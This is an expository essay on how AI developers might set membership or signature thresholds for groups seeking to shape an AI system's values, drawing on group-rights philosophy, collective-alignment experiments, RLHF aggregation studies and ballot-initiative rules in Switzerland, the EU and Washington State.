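# Thresholds for Collective Standing in AI Value Specification

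## What collective standing is and what a threshold decides

Collective standing is a group's entitlement, as a group, to have its preferences considered or acted on. Churches seek it when they ask a state for legal recognition, and trade unions when they ask an employer to bargain. Companies that build AI systems now face similar claims. Suppose a religious body asks the developer of an AI assistant to have the assistant observe the group's weekly rest day by putting off routine work and holding back reminders from sunset on Friday to sunset on Saturday. Before the developer can weigh the request, it has to find out who is asking, because the request might come from two million believers or from one person. The usual way to sort such cases is to set a threshold, which is the number or share of people a group must show before it gains an entitlement.

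Value specification means deciding and recording how an AI system should behave. The record can consist of written principles, data on which answers people prefer, the rewards that steer training, or settings that users choose. Written principles are the easiest to inspect. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic intends for its assistant Claude and states that the document directly shapes how Claude behaves. The counterpart for ChatGPT is the Model Spec, which OpenAI reorganized around five values in October 2026, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) treats the choice of what goes into such documents as a governance problem, which calls for legitimate input from the people the systems affect.

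### A group's claim and its members' claims

Fifty thousand people can each ask for the rest day without any group asking for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* defines a group right as one that a group holds as a group, rather than one that its members hold individually. A right that depends on membership can still be an individual right. A student may use the university library only because she belongs to the university, but she holds that right herself. Similarly, if a law lets members of an indigenous minority fish in certain waters, and each member can exercise that right alone, it is an individual right even though nobody outside the minority has it.

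A workplace case from 2026 shows what an individual claim looks like. In April, Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina and a Unitarian Universalist, asked her employer to excuse her from using AI, on environmental and ethical grounds that she tied to her religion. *The Pope's AI Warning Could Help Workers Seek Religious Exemptions* (Gil, 2026) reports that she had her exemption by May. Her argument would have been the same if she had been the only Unitarian Universalist in the company, so a threshold for collective standing did not apply.

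Joseph Raz gave an influential account of when a claim needs a group behind it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out as three conditions. First, some interest of human beings must justify placing a duty on someone. Second, it must be an interest that individuals have, as members of a group, in a public good, which is open to all of them and which one member's use does not diminish for the rest. Third, no single member's interest in that good must be enough to justify the duty by itself. In the encyclopedia's example of a city with dangerous traffic, one pedestrian's interest in safe walkways does not oblige the city to build them, but the shared interest of all its pedestrians might.

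On this account interests add up, so a group's size affects both whether it has a right and how weighty that right is. Adding up interests is hard to avoid altogether, though some philosophers dislike it. When a linguistic minority wants public provision for its language, the public pays, and it would be odd to ignore how many speakers there are.

A rival conception treats the group as an entity in its own right. Peter French, one of its proponents, distinguishes mere aggregates, such as the people at a bus stop, from organisations with rules, offices and ways of reaching decisions, which persist as members come and go. Others look for solidarity among the members instead. On either version, the number of members matters little. A monastery of twelve could qualify, but forty million users who happen to dislike bullet points would not. Thresholds therefore fit Raz's conception much better,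 and a developer who finds the rival one persuasive should examine how a group is organised before counting its members.

Averaging over individuals, which might seem simpler than considering groups, can produce the right overall figure while getting every group wrong. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view, as quoted in ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026). *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall 50–50 split exactly. This is a mathematical possibility, not a finding about real models, but it explains why a group might want standing of its own even after a developer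 has surveyed everybody.

### Accommodation for members and change for everyone

The rest-day request is ambiguous. The group could be asking for an accommodation for members, which is a change in the system's behaviour that applies only to the group's own members. The assistant would stop responding to believers on Saturdays and work as usual for other users. Or the group could be asking for a change for everyone, in which case the assistant would stop responding to all users on Saturdays. The accommodation would take the developer some engineering work, whereas the change for everyone would deny help to every user who wanted it on a Saturday.

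One member's interest may be enough to justify an accommodation that imposes little burden, and under Raz's third condition no threshold is then needed. The burden is often that small. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, from defaults, which they can. A believer who wants routine work postponed until Sunday can, for the most part, simply tell the assistant so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that the October revision left the ranking of whose instructions prevail fundamentally unchanged, with user-level principles still open to explicit override.

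Acting as a group lets members ask for things they cannot arrange individually. They might want the developer to build and maintain a setting that follows the group's own calendar. They might also want other people's assistants to stop booking them for meetings on their rest day. The second request would change how the system works for all users, though few would notice. Whether a request counts as a change for everyone depends on whose assistants behave differently, regardless of the size of the burden.

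If the religious body asks the developer to make the assistant refuse a member who wants to work on Saturday, the "accommodation" is a restriction that her own group has imposed on her. Denise Réaume, a legal theorist whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, holds that group rights to shared goods such as a culture or a language are rights against outsiders. She does not propose a right to make reluctant people take part, which would be too onerous for them. A setting that each member can switch off stays within that limit.

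### The six parts of a threshold

A threshold rule has to specify six things, including the number, which is what people tend to argue about. If the rule leaves any of them open, someone will settle it later, probably during a dispute.

1. Who counts as a supporter. For the rest day this could mean enrolled members of the religion, anyone who signs a petition, or users who say they would switch the setting on.
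2. The base population, the people among whom a group's share is counted. It could be all users of the service, its users in one country, or that country's residents. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ask whose answers a general model such as ChatGPT should match, and leave the question open.
3. The number or share itself.
4. The evidence accepted: a membership roll, signed declarations, a census, a survey, or accounts that demonstrably belong to different people. Surveys serve small groups badly, because, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, each finer division of a sample leaves fewer respondents behind every estimate.
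5. The period for which standing lasts. A group might qualify once and for good, for a fixed term, or for as long as its support holds up.
6. The entitlement, which is what the group gains by passing: a hearing, a vote, a legal status, or a change in the system's behaviour.

The period depends on what one thinks a group is. If the right belongs to an enduring organisation, the organisation still holds it when members change, but if the right belongs jointly to the members, every arrival and departure changes who holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this matters little in practice while the members' interests stay reasonably continuous. A developer who counts members would then have reason to recount them from time to time and to ask whether they still want the same thing.

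The parts also interact. A rule that demands 50,000 names and accepts any name typed into a web form may be easier to pass than one that demands 5,000 enrolled members with checked identities. Entitlements can also distort the count. If each group with at least 10,000 supporters gets one vote on changes to the specification, a body of 40,000 could register as four groups and cast four votes. Wu and Bodhwani describe the same weakness in models that give each perspective equal weight, where splitting one perspective in two raises its influence even though nobody has changed their mind.

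### Absolute numbers and shares

A threshold can be a fixed number of people or a fraction of the base population. In a country with a stable population, the choice matters little because either figure converts easily into the other. Slovakia, for example, requires a religion to have 50,000 members before registering it, which is about 0.9 percent of the country's 5.4 million people. The choice matters a great deal when someone applies a national rule to a global service, because 50,000 people are a much smaller fraction of a larger population.

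| Rule | Country of 5.4 million | Service with one billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 people | about 0.9% of the population | 0.005% of users |
| 0.1% of the base population | 5,400 people | 1,000,000 people |

The service's base population is about 185 times as large as the country's, so a fixed number of supporters is a much smaller share of it, and a fixed percentage requires about 185 times as many supporters. A group of 50,000 has more than nine times the support that the 0.1% rule requires in the country, but only a twentieth of what it requires on the service.

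Most religions would fail the second test. A billion users is roughly one person in eight worldwide, so a religion whose followers use the service at the average rate would need about eight million followers to have one million users. A group that had just qualified under a 0.1% rule would also lose its standing if the user base doubled and the group stayed the same size. The fixed number has the opposite weakness, because 50,000 is a small number of names to collect or invent among a billion accounts.

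Using a national base population would let a group whose members live mostly in one country meet a threshold it would otherwise miss, but it would not help a group of the same size scattered over sixty countries. The choice of base population therefore decides many cases in advance.

### Two ways to be wrong

A threshold can admit a spurious group, one whose supporters are fake or do not share the preference that its organisers claim for them. It can also exclude a genuine group. Raising the threshold makes the first error less likely but the second more likely. In an invented example of this trade-off, seven groups apply for standing. Four are genuine, with 3,000, 8,000, 20,000 and 60,000 members. The other three are campaigns that pad their lists with fake accounts, with 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 names.

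| Threshold | Spurious groups admitted | Genuine groups excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 |
| 15,000 | 1 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 3 |

Each rule makes three mistakes, so the rules are equally good if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If admitting a spurious group does three times as much harm as excluding a genuine one, the totals from the lowest threshold to the highest are 7, 5 and 3, and the highest is best. With the weights reversed, they are 5, 7 and 9, and the lowest is best. The right threshold therefore depends on what standing entitles a group to. Admitting a spurious group wastes an afternoon if the entitlement is a hearing, but if it is a change for everyone, a few thousand fake accounts will have changed how a system behaves for a billion people.

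Better evidence can reduce the errors without this trade-off. If a check removes nine in ten of the false names, the spurious campaigns are left with only 200, 1,000 and 4,000 names. The 5,000 threshold then admits none of them and still excludes only the smallest genuine group. But genuine groups have to go through the check too, and members of a persecuted religion may have good reason not to identify themselves to a company. If half the members of each genuine group decline to identify themselves, the same threshold excludes two of the four groups.

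Excluding the group of 3,000 may not be a mistake. On Raz's account, its members may be sincere and still have too little at stake, taken together, to justify a burdensome duty. A minimum headcount serves both to screen out fake accounts and to decide whether a group's interests outweigh that burden. A developer who sets the minimum at 50,000 for fear of fake accounts has therefore also decided, perhaps unintentionally, that the interests of 20,000 real people are not enough to justify the duty.

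### Whether anyone uses such a threshold now

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes a formal membership threshold for group standing in its published accounts of how outside views reach its specification. Laws on religions and trade unions do contain such thresholds, but it is unclear from the companies' documents whether any AI statute does. The closest research proposal comes from Sorensen and colleagues, who suggest that developers could poll people on which answers to a contested question are reasonable and set "a minimum threshold of support". They name no figure, and the threshold would apply to answers rather than groups.

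Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad set of staff from different departments approves the final text. Outsiders contribute through feedback forms, public criticism and exercises such as surveys. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people and identified preferences shared across the group. That method would be unlikely to pick up a small religion's wish for a rest day.

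Religious groups have come closer to being heard, by invitation. Anthropic and OpenAI met some of them at a roundtable, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026). Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reports dialogues with people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. It gives no minimum size for a group to take part, and says the company does not want to align Claude with one tradition. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that one participant received an e-mail and another came through a friend of a friend after the company had asked for names. The second, the ethicist Brian Patrick Green, found everybody keen to listen and also recalled "a question of what do we do with this information".

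## How group preferences enter AI systems today

People's preferences enter an AI system at five places: the written specification, the public consultations that inform it, the ratings that people give to sample answers, the reward model that turns those ratings into a training signal, and the settings that let users adjust the finished product. Even without a formal membership threshold, some preferences are lost at each of these places, and somebody decides which groups to consider.

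### Three ways to reflect a disagreement

Whether a group's preference has survived depends on what the model is supposed to do when people disagree. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralism. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether it is all right to answer work e-mail on a Saturday, and 2% of the population object on religious grounds.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, political scientists' term for the range of views that the public finds acceptable. A model of this kind responds to a question x with the whole set of reasonable answers, W(x), instead of picking one. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" agree with it. Whether a minority view is included can therefore depend on what share of the population counts as significant. An assistant would mention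 the religious objection to Saturday e-mail if the threshold were 1%, but not if it were 5%. Sorensen and colleagues suggest setting a minimum threshold of support, which would settle this. They worry that a badly drawn range would lead to false balance, where a model presents a fringe opinion as the equal of a widely held one.

Under steerable pluralism, a model can answer faithfully from a chosen viewpoint, such as that of a culture, a school of thought or a particular value. Only believers who select their religion get its objections, and they get them every time they ask. The group's size doesn't matter here, but somebody has to decide which viewpoints to offer, and Sorensen and colleagues concede that this choice can be subjective or arbitrary.

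Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a reference population would. The assistant would raise the religious objection in about one conversation in fifty, even when talking with believers. This suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey better than a person who wants advice. This approach has no cut-off, but someone must choose the reference population.

The way a model's fit is measured can reintroduce a cut-off. Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which respondents split 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, while a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. Total variation distance, a common measure of the gap, is half the sum of the absolute differences, here 0.1. That looks like a good fit, although the model never gives an answer that one respondent in ten chose. Wu and Bodhwani's survey of the field, which runs to October 2026, also found that 29 of 70 works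 stated both what the model should do with disagreement and which real people supplied the standard, but none of the 29 tested Overton pluralism for a particular country or subgroup.

### Written specifications

Company staff choose whose views go into a specification. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that in 2023 Claude's constitution was a list of 58 principles compiled by Anthropic employees, partly from outside sources such as the United Nations Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A group's concerns could be included if they appeared in a document the employees chose to borrow from.

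OpenAI says that dozens of people have written text for its Model Spec. Most revisions respond to public complaints, problems that staff notice, changes in safety policy, or new products. The working threshold is agreement among the staff who review a change, and nobody counts how many people support it. OpenAI reports that reviewers often reach real consensus once they write the trade-offs down precisely.

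The threshold for adopting a proposal also depends on what it would change. The Model Spec gives every instruction an authority level, and OpenAI has said that it is less likely to adopt changes from public input at higher levels. The religious body from the earlier example would therefore have a better chance if it asked for a default that users can switch off rather than a rule that binds them. This is sensible because a mistaken hard rule does more harm than a mistaken default, but OpenAI does not quantify the difference in likelihood.

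### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot and then trained a model on the resulting rules. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) believe this model was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public in this way.

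The 1,002 participants matched the US adult population on age, gender, income and geography. The team relied on the survey company's tracking tools, so it could not balance the panel by race. It also excluded people who had neither read about nor discussed generative AI, because unscreened participants in the pilots had submitted off-topic statements.

Participants used Polis, an open-source online tool for finding out what a large group thinks. Each person votes "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add new ones, in this case only after casting 30 votes. The software then places participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes and sorts those who lie close together into clusters, which it treats as opinion groups. Nobody picks these groups in advance, and their members may have nothing in common except similar votes. In this case, the software found two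 clusters.

The panel submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators from the Collective Intelligence Project kept 275 of the statements. Many of the others were duplicates or nonsense, but the moderators also removed statements about what a product can do rather than the values it should follow. They could easily have removed a proposal to put off routine tasks on Saturdays for the same reason.

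Huang and colleagues ranked the remaining statements by a score called group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated rates of agreement in the clusters:

score of a statement = (share of cluster A that agrees) × (share of cluster B that agrees)

They then needed a cut-off but had, as they put it, no particular "true" reference point for one. So they counted the distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, found 95, and worked down the ranking until they had 95 ideas from the public, which gave an effective threshold of 0.723. They matched the number because they expected training to go more smoothly with a document of familiar length. But this made the threshold for the public's statements depend on how many ideas Anthropic's employees had happened to include in their own constitution, and a shorter one would have raised it.

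A score of 0.723 is hard to reach. Agreement of 85% in both clusters gives 0.7225, just short of it. If one cluster is unanimous, the other still has to reach 72.3%. With three clusters, each would need about 90%, so the agreement required also depends on how many clusters the software finds. The median score was 0.70, so somewhat fewer than half of the 275 statements can have passed.

The formula does not account for cluster size, so a small cluster can block a rule as effectively as a large one. This protects minorities from rules they dislike but gives them no way to obtain a rule that only they want. Suppose 20 participants had belonged to the religion with the Saturday rest day, and all had backed a statement asking the assistant to observe it. They would probably have been too few to form a cluster, and even as a cluster they would have needed most other participants to agree. Anthropic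 lists "AI should be an ordained minister" among the statements that failed for lack of general support. Two others failed because the clusters disagreed about them. One put the common good before individual rights, and the other put individual liberty before collective welfare.

A minority can do well under such a rule when the majority sympathises. Disabled people did not have to show how large a group they were for the public constitution to include a principle that the model should be accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities. Anthropic's own list had no specific principle on this subject.

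Huang and colleagues trained one small model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two performed about equally well in language and mathematics. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the reduction was comparatively large for disability. The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, so the experiment is better evidence about how to select principles than about whether models follow them.

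### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI had already run pilot studies with around 1,000 people when it released an earlier version of the Model Spec, and it said then that it wanted much broader public input. The collective alignment exercise it published in August 2025 involved about as many people but was more international. Participants lived in 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

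Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might differ, ranked four candidate answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI did not ask them to propose rules. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec as written. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

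OpenAI used two methods to turn those gaps into proposed changes to the Model Spec. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes, and kept those that brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against the participants' written reasons. The automated method copes better with large numbers of people, but the researcher picked up nuances that it missed. The automated method may also be worse for minorities. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) points out that language models' summaries often under-represent minority viewpoints.

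To be adopted, a participant's view had to relate to one of the prompts OpenAI had selected, be widely shared, and pass an internal review in which staff weighed it against safety policy, product plans and practical limits. OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and set some aside. It did not specify what level of support would have been enough, and it did not take the final wording back to the participants.

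The 80% figure is an average, and a group making up 0.1% of the population would have had about one member among the participants. OpenAI acknowledged that no single default will satisfy everyone, and left disagreement among participants to later research.

In March 2026 OpenAI still listed collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms it was investing in, and Anthropic has since held its dialogues with invited religious groups. The development to watch is OpenAI's 2025 idea of offering several sets of defaults that reflect different value systems. A developer can base a single set on what most people share, but to offer several it has to decide which groups get their own, and it would then need something like a threshold for collective standing.

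### Ratings from people

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the sort of answer these raters prefer. Whoever recruits the raters chooses which groups are represented. When raters disagree, the method of combining their ratings determines whose view the model learns.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, measured how much that method matters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. About three people on average rated each answer, and they disagreed in 85.3% of cases.

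The team then trained models on five versions of the toxicity ratings that differed only in how they handled disagreement. It repeated this on seven models and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, score the toxicity of the results. Ali and colleagues report these changes relative to the same models without the extra training:

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
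| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use only the first rater | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Having less data to train on probably explains part of the poor result for unanimous ratings, since only about one answer in seven qualified. It is a weaker explanation for majority voting, because averaging also reduces each answer to a single rating and did almost as well as keeping them all. Averaging differs from majority voting in that a dissenting rater can still shift the result.

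The choice of raters mattered too, though less. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. The gap between majority voting and keeping all ratings was 0.084, more than twice as large. A developer could recruit a balanced pool of raters and then lose much of the benefit by taking a majority vote on every answer. The outcome is narrow, however. Most people want lower toxicity, and the study does not show that the dissenters got the behaviour they had asked for.

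A developer can also change who counts as a rater. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) borrowed sortition from citizens' assemblies, which choose members by lot within quotas that make the panel resemble a population. They started from a public dataset with 1,394 raters and set quotas to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members. Their algorithm chose the lottery that gave the rater least likely to be selected the highest possible chance.

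Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. The "hard panel" trains only on the preferences of 145 raters drawn in one lottery. The "soft panel" includes every rater but weights each by the probability of being drawn, so a rater who would sit on 30% of panels gets a weight of 0.3. They prove that the soft panel's training objective equals the hard panel's objective averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw.

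The evaluation used the 75 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, with 40 questions generated on each. GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers to these 3,000 questions five times. With the largest model tested, which had 8 billion parameters, the hard panel beat training on all raters in 61.8% of comparisons and the soft panel in 52.0%, where 50% would be a tie.

The soft panel's result was small, but it is the better guide to what to expect from the method. The hard panel did much better, but the main experiments used only one draw, so some of its lead may be due to luck. The measure also favours shared opinions. Each of the 75 principles needed support from both Polis clusters, so a model that scores well has moved towards views that most Americans hold, and its score is little evidence of how it treats views specific to one group.

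The quotas also contain a threshold, because Sana and colleagues set no quota for people who answered "Other" or "Prefer not to say". A religion listed on the questionnaire is guaranteed representation on the panel, while one that falls under "Other" may have no members there. Whoever drafted the questionnaire set this threshold, presumably without thinking of it as a decision about standing.

### Reward models

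A reward model predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and training pushes the AI system towards answers with high predicted ratings. Developers who train a single reward model on everyone's ratings in effect average the ratings of different groups. They can instead predict each group's rating separately and then choose how to combine the predictions.

The choice of aggregation rule can reverse the outcome. Suppose three groups would give one answer scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and would all give another answer 0.5. The first answer wins if the rule uses the average score, by 0.6 to 0.5, or the highest score, by 0.9 to 0.5. The second wins if the rule uses the lowest score, by 0.5 to 0.1. Under this minimum rule, any recognised group can block an answer, however few members it has, so it matters a great deal which groups are recognised.

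Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared the average, the minimum and the maximum with an adaptive rule of their own. Their rule contains an explicit cut-off. It first measures how evenly an answer satisfies the groups:

fairness index = 1 / (1 + (standard deviation of the groups' scores / their mean)²)

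If the index is at least 0.9, the rule takes a plain average. Below that, it gives more weight to groups that the model has served badly so far. An index of 0.9 corresponds to a standard deviation of one third of the mean. The first answer in the example above has an index of 0.74, so the dissatisfied group would get extra weight if the model had served it badly before.

The adaptive rule reached an index of about 0.99 on two of the measures. A model with only ordinary fine-tuning scored between 0.83 and 0.98, so the improvement was modest in some cases. The experiments tested a small model on multiple-choice survey questions, which are very different from conversation.

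Their groups were countries, because the survey data was grouped by country. The plain average counts every country equally, whatever its population. A religious minority scattered over sixty countries would count only as a small part of each national figure, and no rule for combining countries could recover its preferences. Wu and Bodhwani make the related point that training in general cannot recover options that nobody offered to the raters.

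### Settings for one user or community

Small groups can express their preferences most easily through settings, since one member can change a default alone. OpenAI allows the assistant to infer a preferred tone or style from context, but says it should depart from defaults such as objectivity only on an explicit instruction.

A community can go further by building its own product on a developer's model, with standing instructions that apply to every user. This takes money and technical skill, which a wealthy organisation of 500 people may have and a poor one of 500,000 may lack.

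A ready-made setting labelled with the name of a religion or nationality raises a different problem, because the developer has to know what the label should do. A model may respond to it by exaggerating a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani propose comparing the model's answers with those of real members, both with the setting on and with it off:

improvement = (distance from members' answers with the setting off) − (distance with it on)

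A positive result means the setting has moved the model towards the group, while a negative one means members would have been better served without it. The test requires survey answers from members. If a group is too small to show up in surveys and nobody surveys it separately, it might get a setting in its name that nobody has checked.

### What a demographic label can establish

Several of these methods use a label such as "conservative", "Black" or "Catholic" to stand for a set of opinions. Wu and Bodhwani object that a label alone is weak evidence of how opinion is distributed within a group. Members differ widely, and a label's meaning can change between surveys or social settings.

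The two training experiments support this. Ali and colleagues measured how much raters within each group agreed about toxicity, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters. The groups did differ on average, with men rating answers as 18% less toxic than women did, but knowing that a rater is a man does little to predict how he will rate a particular answer. In the sortition experiment, only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, although the quotas described American adults. Some places meant for Americans therefore went to Britons of the right age, religion and education, and Sana and colleagues themselves call quotas "imperfect proxies for values".

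Wu and Bodhwani argue that developers can still justify using group labels to define a reference population and to audit how well a model serves it. Without labels, a developer could not discover that a model works badly for one religion, because the average would hide the failure. They consider it a mistake to infer a group's opinion from its label when developers could ask the members. They also recommend including questions that groups answer in nearly the same way, because a model that portrays the groups as different on those questions is stereotyping.

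The reply is convincing about auditing, but it does not justify a claim to standing based only on a label. If a census records two million followers of the religion with the Saturday rest day, the developer learns how many people the request might concern, but would have to ask them to learn how many want the change. Some of them work on Saturdays, and others would find it presumptuous for an assistant to observe the day on their behalf.

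## Signature thresholds for ballot measures

A ballot measure is a proposal that citizens vote on directly. In many places, a group can put one on the ballot by collecting enough signatures. The signers don't need to belong to any organisation or share anything except the request, so signature rules are a natural model for people who want an AI developer to consider a change but have no church or union to speak for them.

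### What signatures buy

In Switzerland, a popular initiative that collects 100,000 valid signatures within 18 months forces a national vote on its proposed change to the constitution. The change takes effect only if a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons, the country's member states, accept it. Swiss voters have rejected roughly nine in ten initiatives since 1891, so the signatures are poor evidence of what the majority wants. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's account of the process, *Eidg. Volksbegehren*, also describes the optional referendum, in which 50,000 signatures within 100 days force a vote on a law that Parliament has passed. Eight cantons together can force the same vote without signatures.

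An initiative also gives its organisers some bargaining power. Each initiative has a committee of 7 to 27 people. Every signature sheet lists their names and addresses and must include a clause allowing them to withdraw the initiative. The committee can therefore offer to withdraw it in return for a concession from Parliament, and the 100,000 signers have no say in the deal. A developer negotiating with a group would need to know who can settle on its behalf, and could not learn this from a list of names.

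The European Citizens' Initiative gives signatories less power than a ballot measure does. If an initiative collects one million signatures within 12 months, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, must meet the organisers and explain within six months what action it will take, if any. More than 1.7 million people signed One of Us, an initiative to end EU funding for activities that destroy human embryos. The Commission declined to propose a law, and in *Puppinck v Commission* (2019) the EU's Court of Justice upheld its right to decline.

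The religious body from the earlier sections would be in the European position if it secured a hearing and a written answer about its rest day, and in the Swiss position if it secured a vote of all users, but neither would guarantee the change itself.

### How high the thresholds are

Washington State's requirement is several times heavier than the Swiss or European one, relative to population:

| Procedure | Valid signatures | Time allowed | Approximate share of residents |
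|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss popular initiative | 100,000 | 18 months | 1.1% |
| Swiss optional referendum | 50,000 | 100 days | 0.6% |
| European Citizens' Initiative | 1,000,000 | 12 months | 0.2% |
| Washington State initiative, 2024 | 324,516 | about 6 months | 4% |

The difficulty of meeting a signature threshold depends on the time allowed as well as the total. A Swiss initiative needs about 183 valid signatures a day, while a referendum needs 500 a day, although its total is half as large. The Bitcoin initiative reached its deadline on 30 June 2026 without submitting enough signatures, according to the Bundeskanzlei's *Eidgenössische Volksinitiative «Für eine finanziell starke, souveräne und verantwortungsvolle Schweiz (Bitcoin-Initiative)»* (2026). An earlier initiative on the Swiss financial sector qualified after its committee submitted 110,654 signatures, which was about a tenth more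 than required before the official checks.

Switzerland requires a fixed number of signatures, which becomes easier to reach as the population grows. It last raised the number in 1977, from 50,000 to 100,000, when the country had about 6.3 million residents. It now has more than nine million. In *100ألف توقيع لإطلاق مبادرة شعبية*, Riva (2026) asks whether the threshold has become too low. Sean Müller, a political scientist she consulted, advises caution before concluding that it has.

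Washington requires signatures equal to 8% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. Low turnout in that election makes it easier for petitions to qualify over the next few years. The requirement rose from 241,153 signatures in 2010 to 324,516 in 2024. Some states also require more signatures for measures with greater legal force. In California, proposing an ordinary law takes signatures equal to 5% of the votes for governor, and proposing a constitutional amendment takes 8%.

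### How Washington tests a petition

Washington officials can accept a petition after checking 3% of its signatures, using a test set out in the Washington Administrative Code. In 2024 the sponsors of Initiative 2066, a measure on access to natural gas, submitted 533,005 signatures. The Washington Secretary of State's *Certification of Initiative to the People I-2066* (2024) records how officials applied the test.

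Officials drew 15,991 signatures at random. They checked whether each signer was a registered voter, whether the signature looked reasonably like the one on file, and whether it appeared twice in the sample. They found 12,960 valid signatures, 3,013 invalid ones and 18 pairs of duplicates. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Estimate the invalid signatures in the whole petition, with an allowance for an unlucky draw. The allowance is 1.5 × √3,013, or about 82. Dividing 3,013 + 82 by the sampling fraction of 0.03 gives an upper limit of 103,172.
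2. Find how many duplicate pairs the petition can afford, given that each pair wastes one signature: 533,005 − 324,516 − 103,172 = 105,317.
3. Work out how many pairs the sample would contain, on average, if the petition had exactly that many: 0.03² × 105,317 ≈ 95.
4. Subtract a second allowance for chance: 95 − 1.65 × √95 ≈ 79.
5. Accept the petition if the sample has fewer pairs than that. It had 18, so Initiative 2066 qualified.

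The certificate lists 105,013 for step 2, but its own figures give 105,317. With either number, about 95 pairs are expected and 18 is far below the limit.

Step 3 squares the sampling fraction because a duplicate pair shows up only if both signatures are in the sample. Each signature has a 3% chance of being sampled, so both have a 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009 chance, or about one in 1,100. Eighteen pairs in the sample therefore imply about 18 ÷ 0.0009 = 20,000 in the whole petition. Multiplying by 33, as for invalid signatures, would give only about 600 pairs and miss more than 19,000 wasted signatures.

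The estimate of 20,000 is rough, because chance could easily have put 14 or 22 pairs in the sample, which would have implied about 15,600 or 24,400. But without the allowances for chance, the best estimate is about 412,600 valid signatures, some 88,000 more than the petition needed.

Sampling is less reliable for finding duplicates in a small petition. Suppose a request for the rest day has 50,000 signatures, of which 2,000 are duplicates. A 3% sample would contain 1.8 matching pairs on average, and about one time in six it would contain none. A developer with a digital list can avoid this problem by having a computer compare every entry, and could use sampling only for checks that take a person's time, such as contacting signers. Without a voter roll, though, neither method would reliably catch somebody who signed under two names.

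### Why a sample can pass a petition but not fail it

If the sample for Initiative 2066 had contained 90 pairs, the estimate for the whole petition would have been about 100,000. The petition could have contained up to 105,317 pairs and still had enough valid signatures, so it would probably have had enough. It would still have failed the test, because 90 is above the test's limit of 79.

The test is strict on purpose. The 1.65 in step 4 means that a petition with slightly too many duplicates would pass only about one time in twenty. This strictness also causes many adequate petitions to fail, so failure is weak evidence that a petition falls short. The rule therefore requires officials to check every signature before rejecting a petition. The Washington Secretary of State's *Initiatives*, a post from 2010, explains that sponsors who submit far more signatures than they need can expect the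 faster check. All six initiatives in 2010 passed on samples. In 2009, Referendum 71 had only just reached its requirement of 120,577, and the full check took more than a month.

If officials wrongly accept a petition, voters can still reject the proposal, but if officials wrongly reject one, the vote never happens. A hearing would likewise give a developer a chance to correct a wrongful acceptance, but an automatic change for everyone would not.

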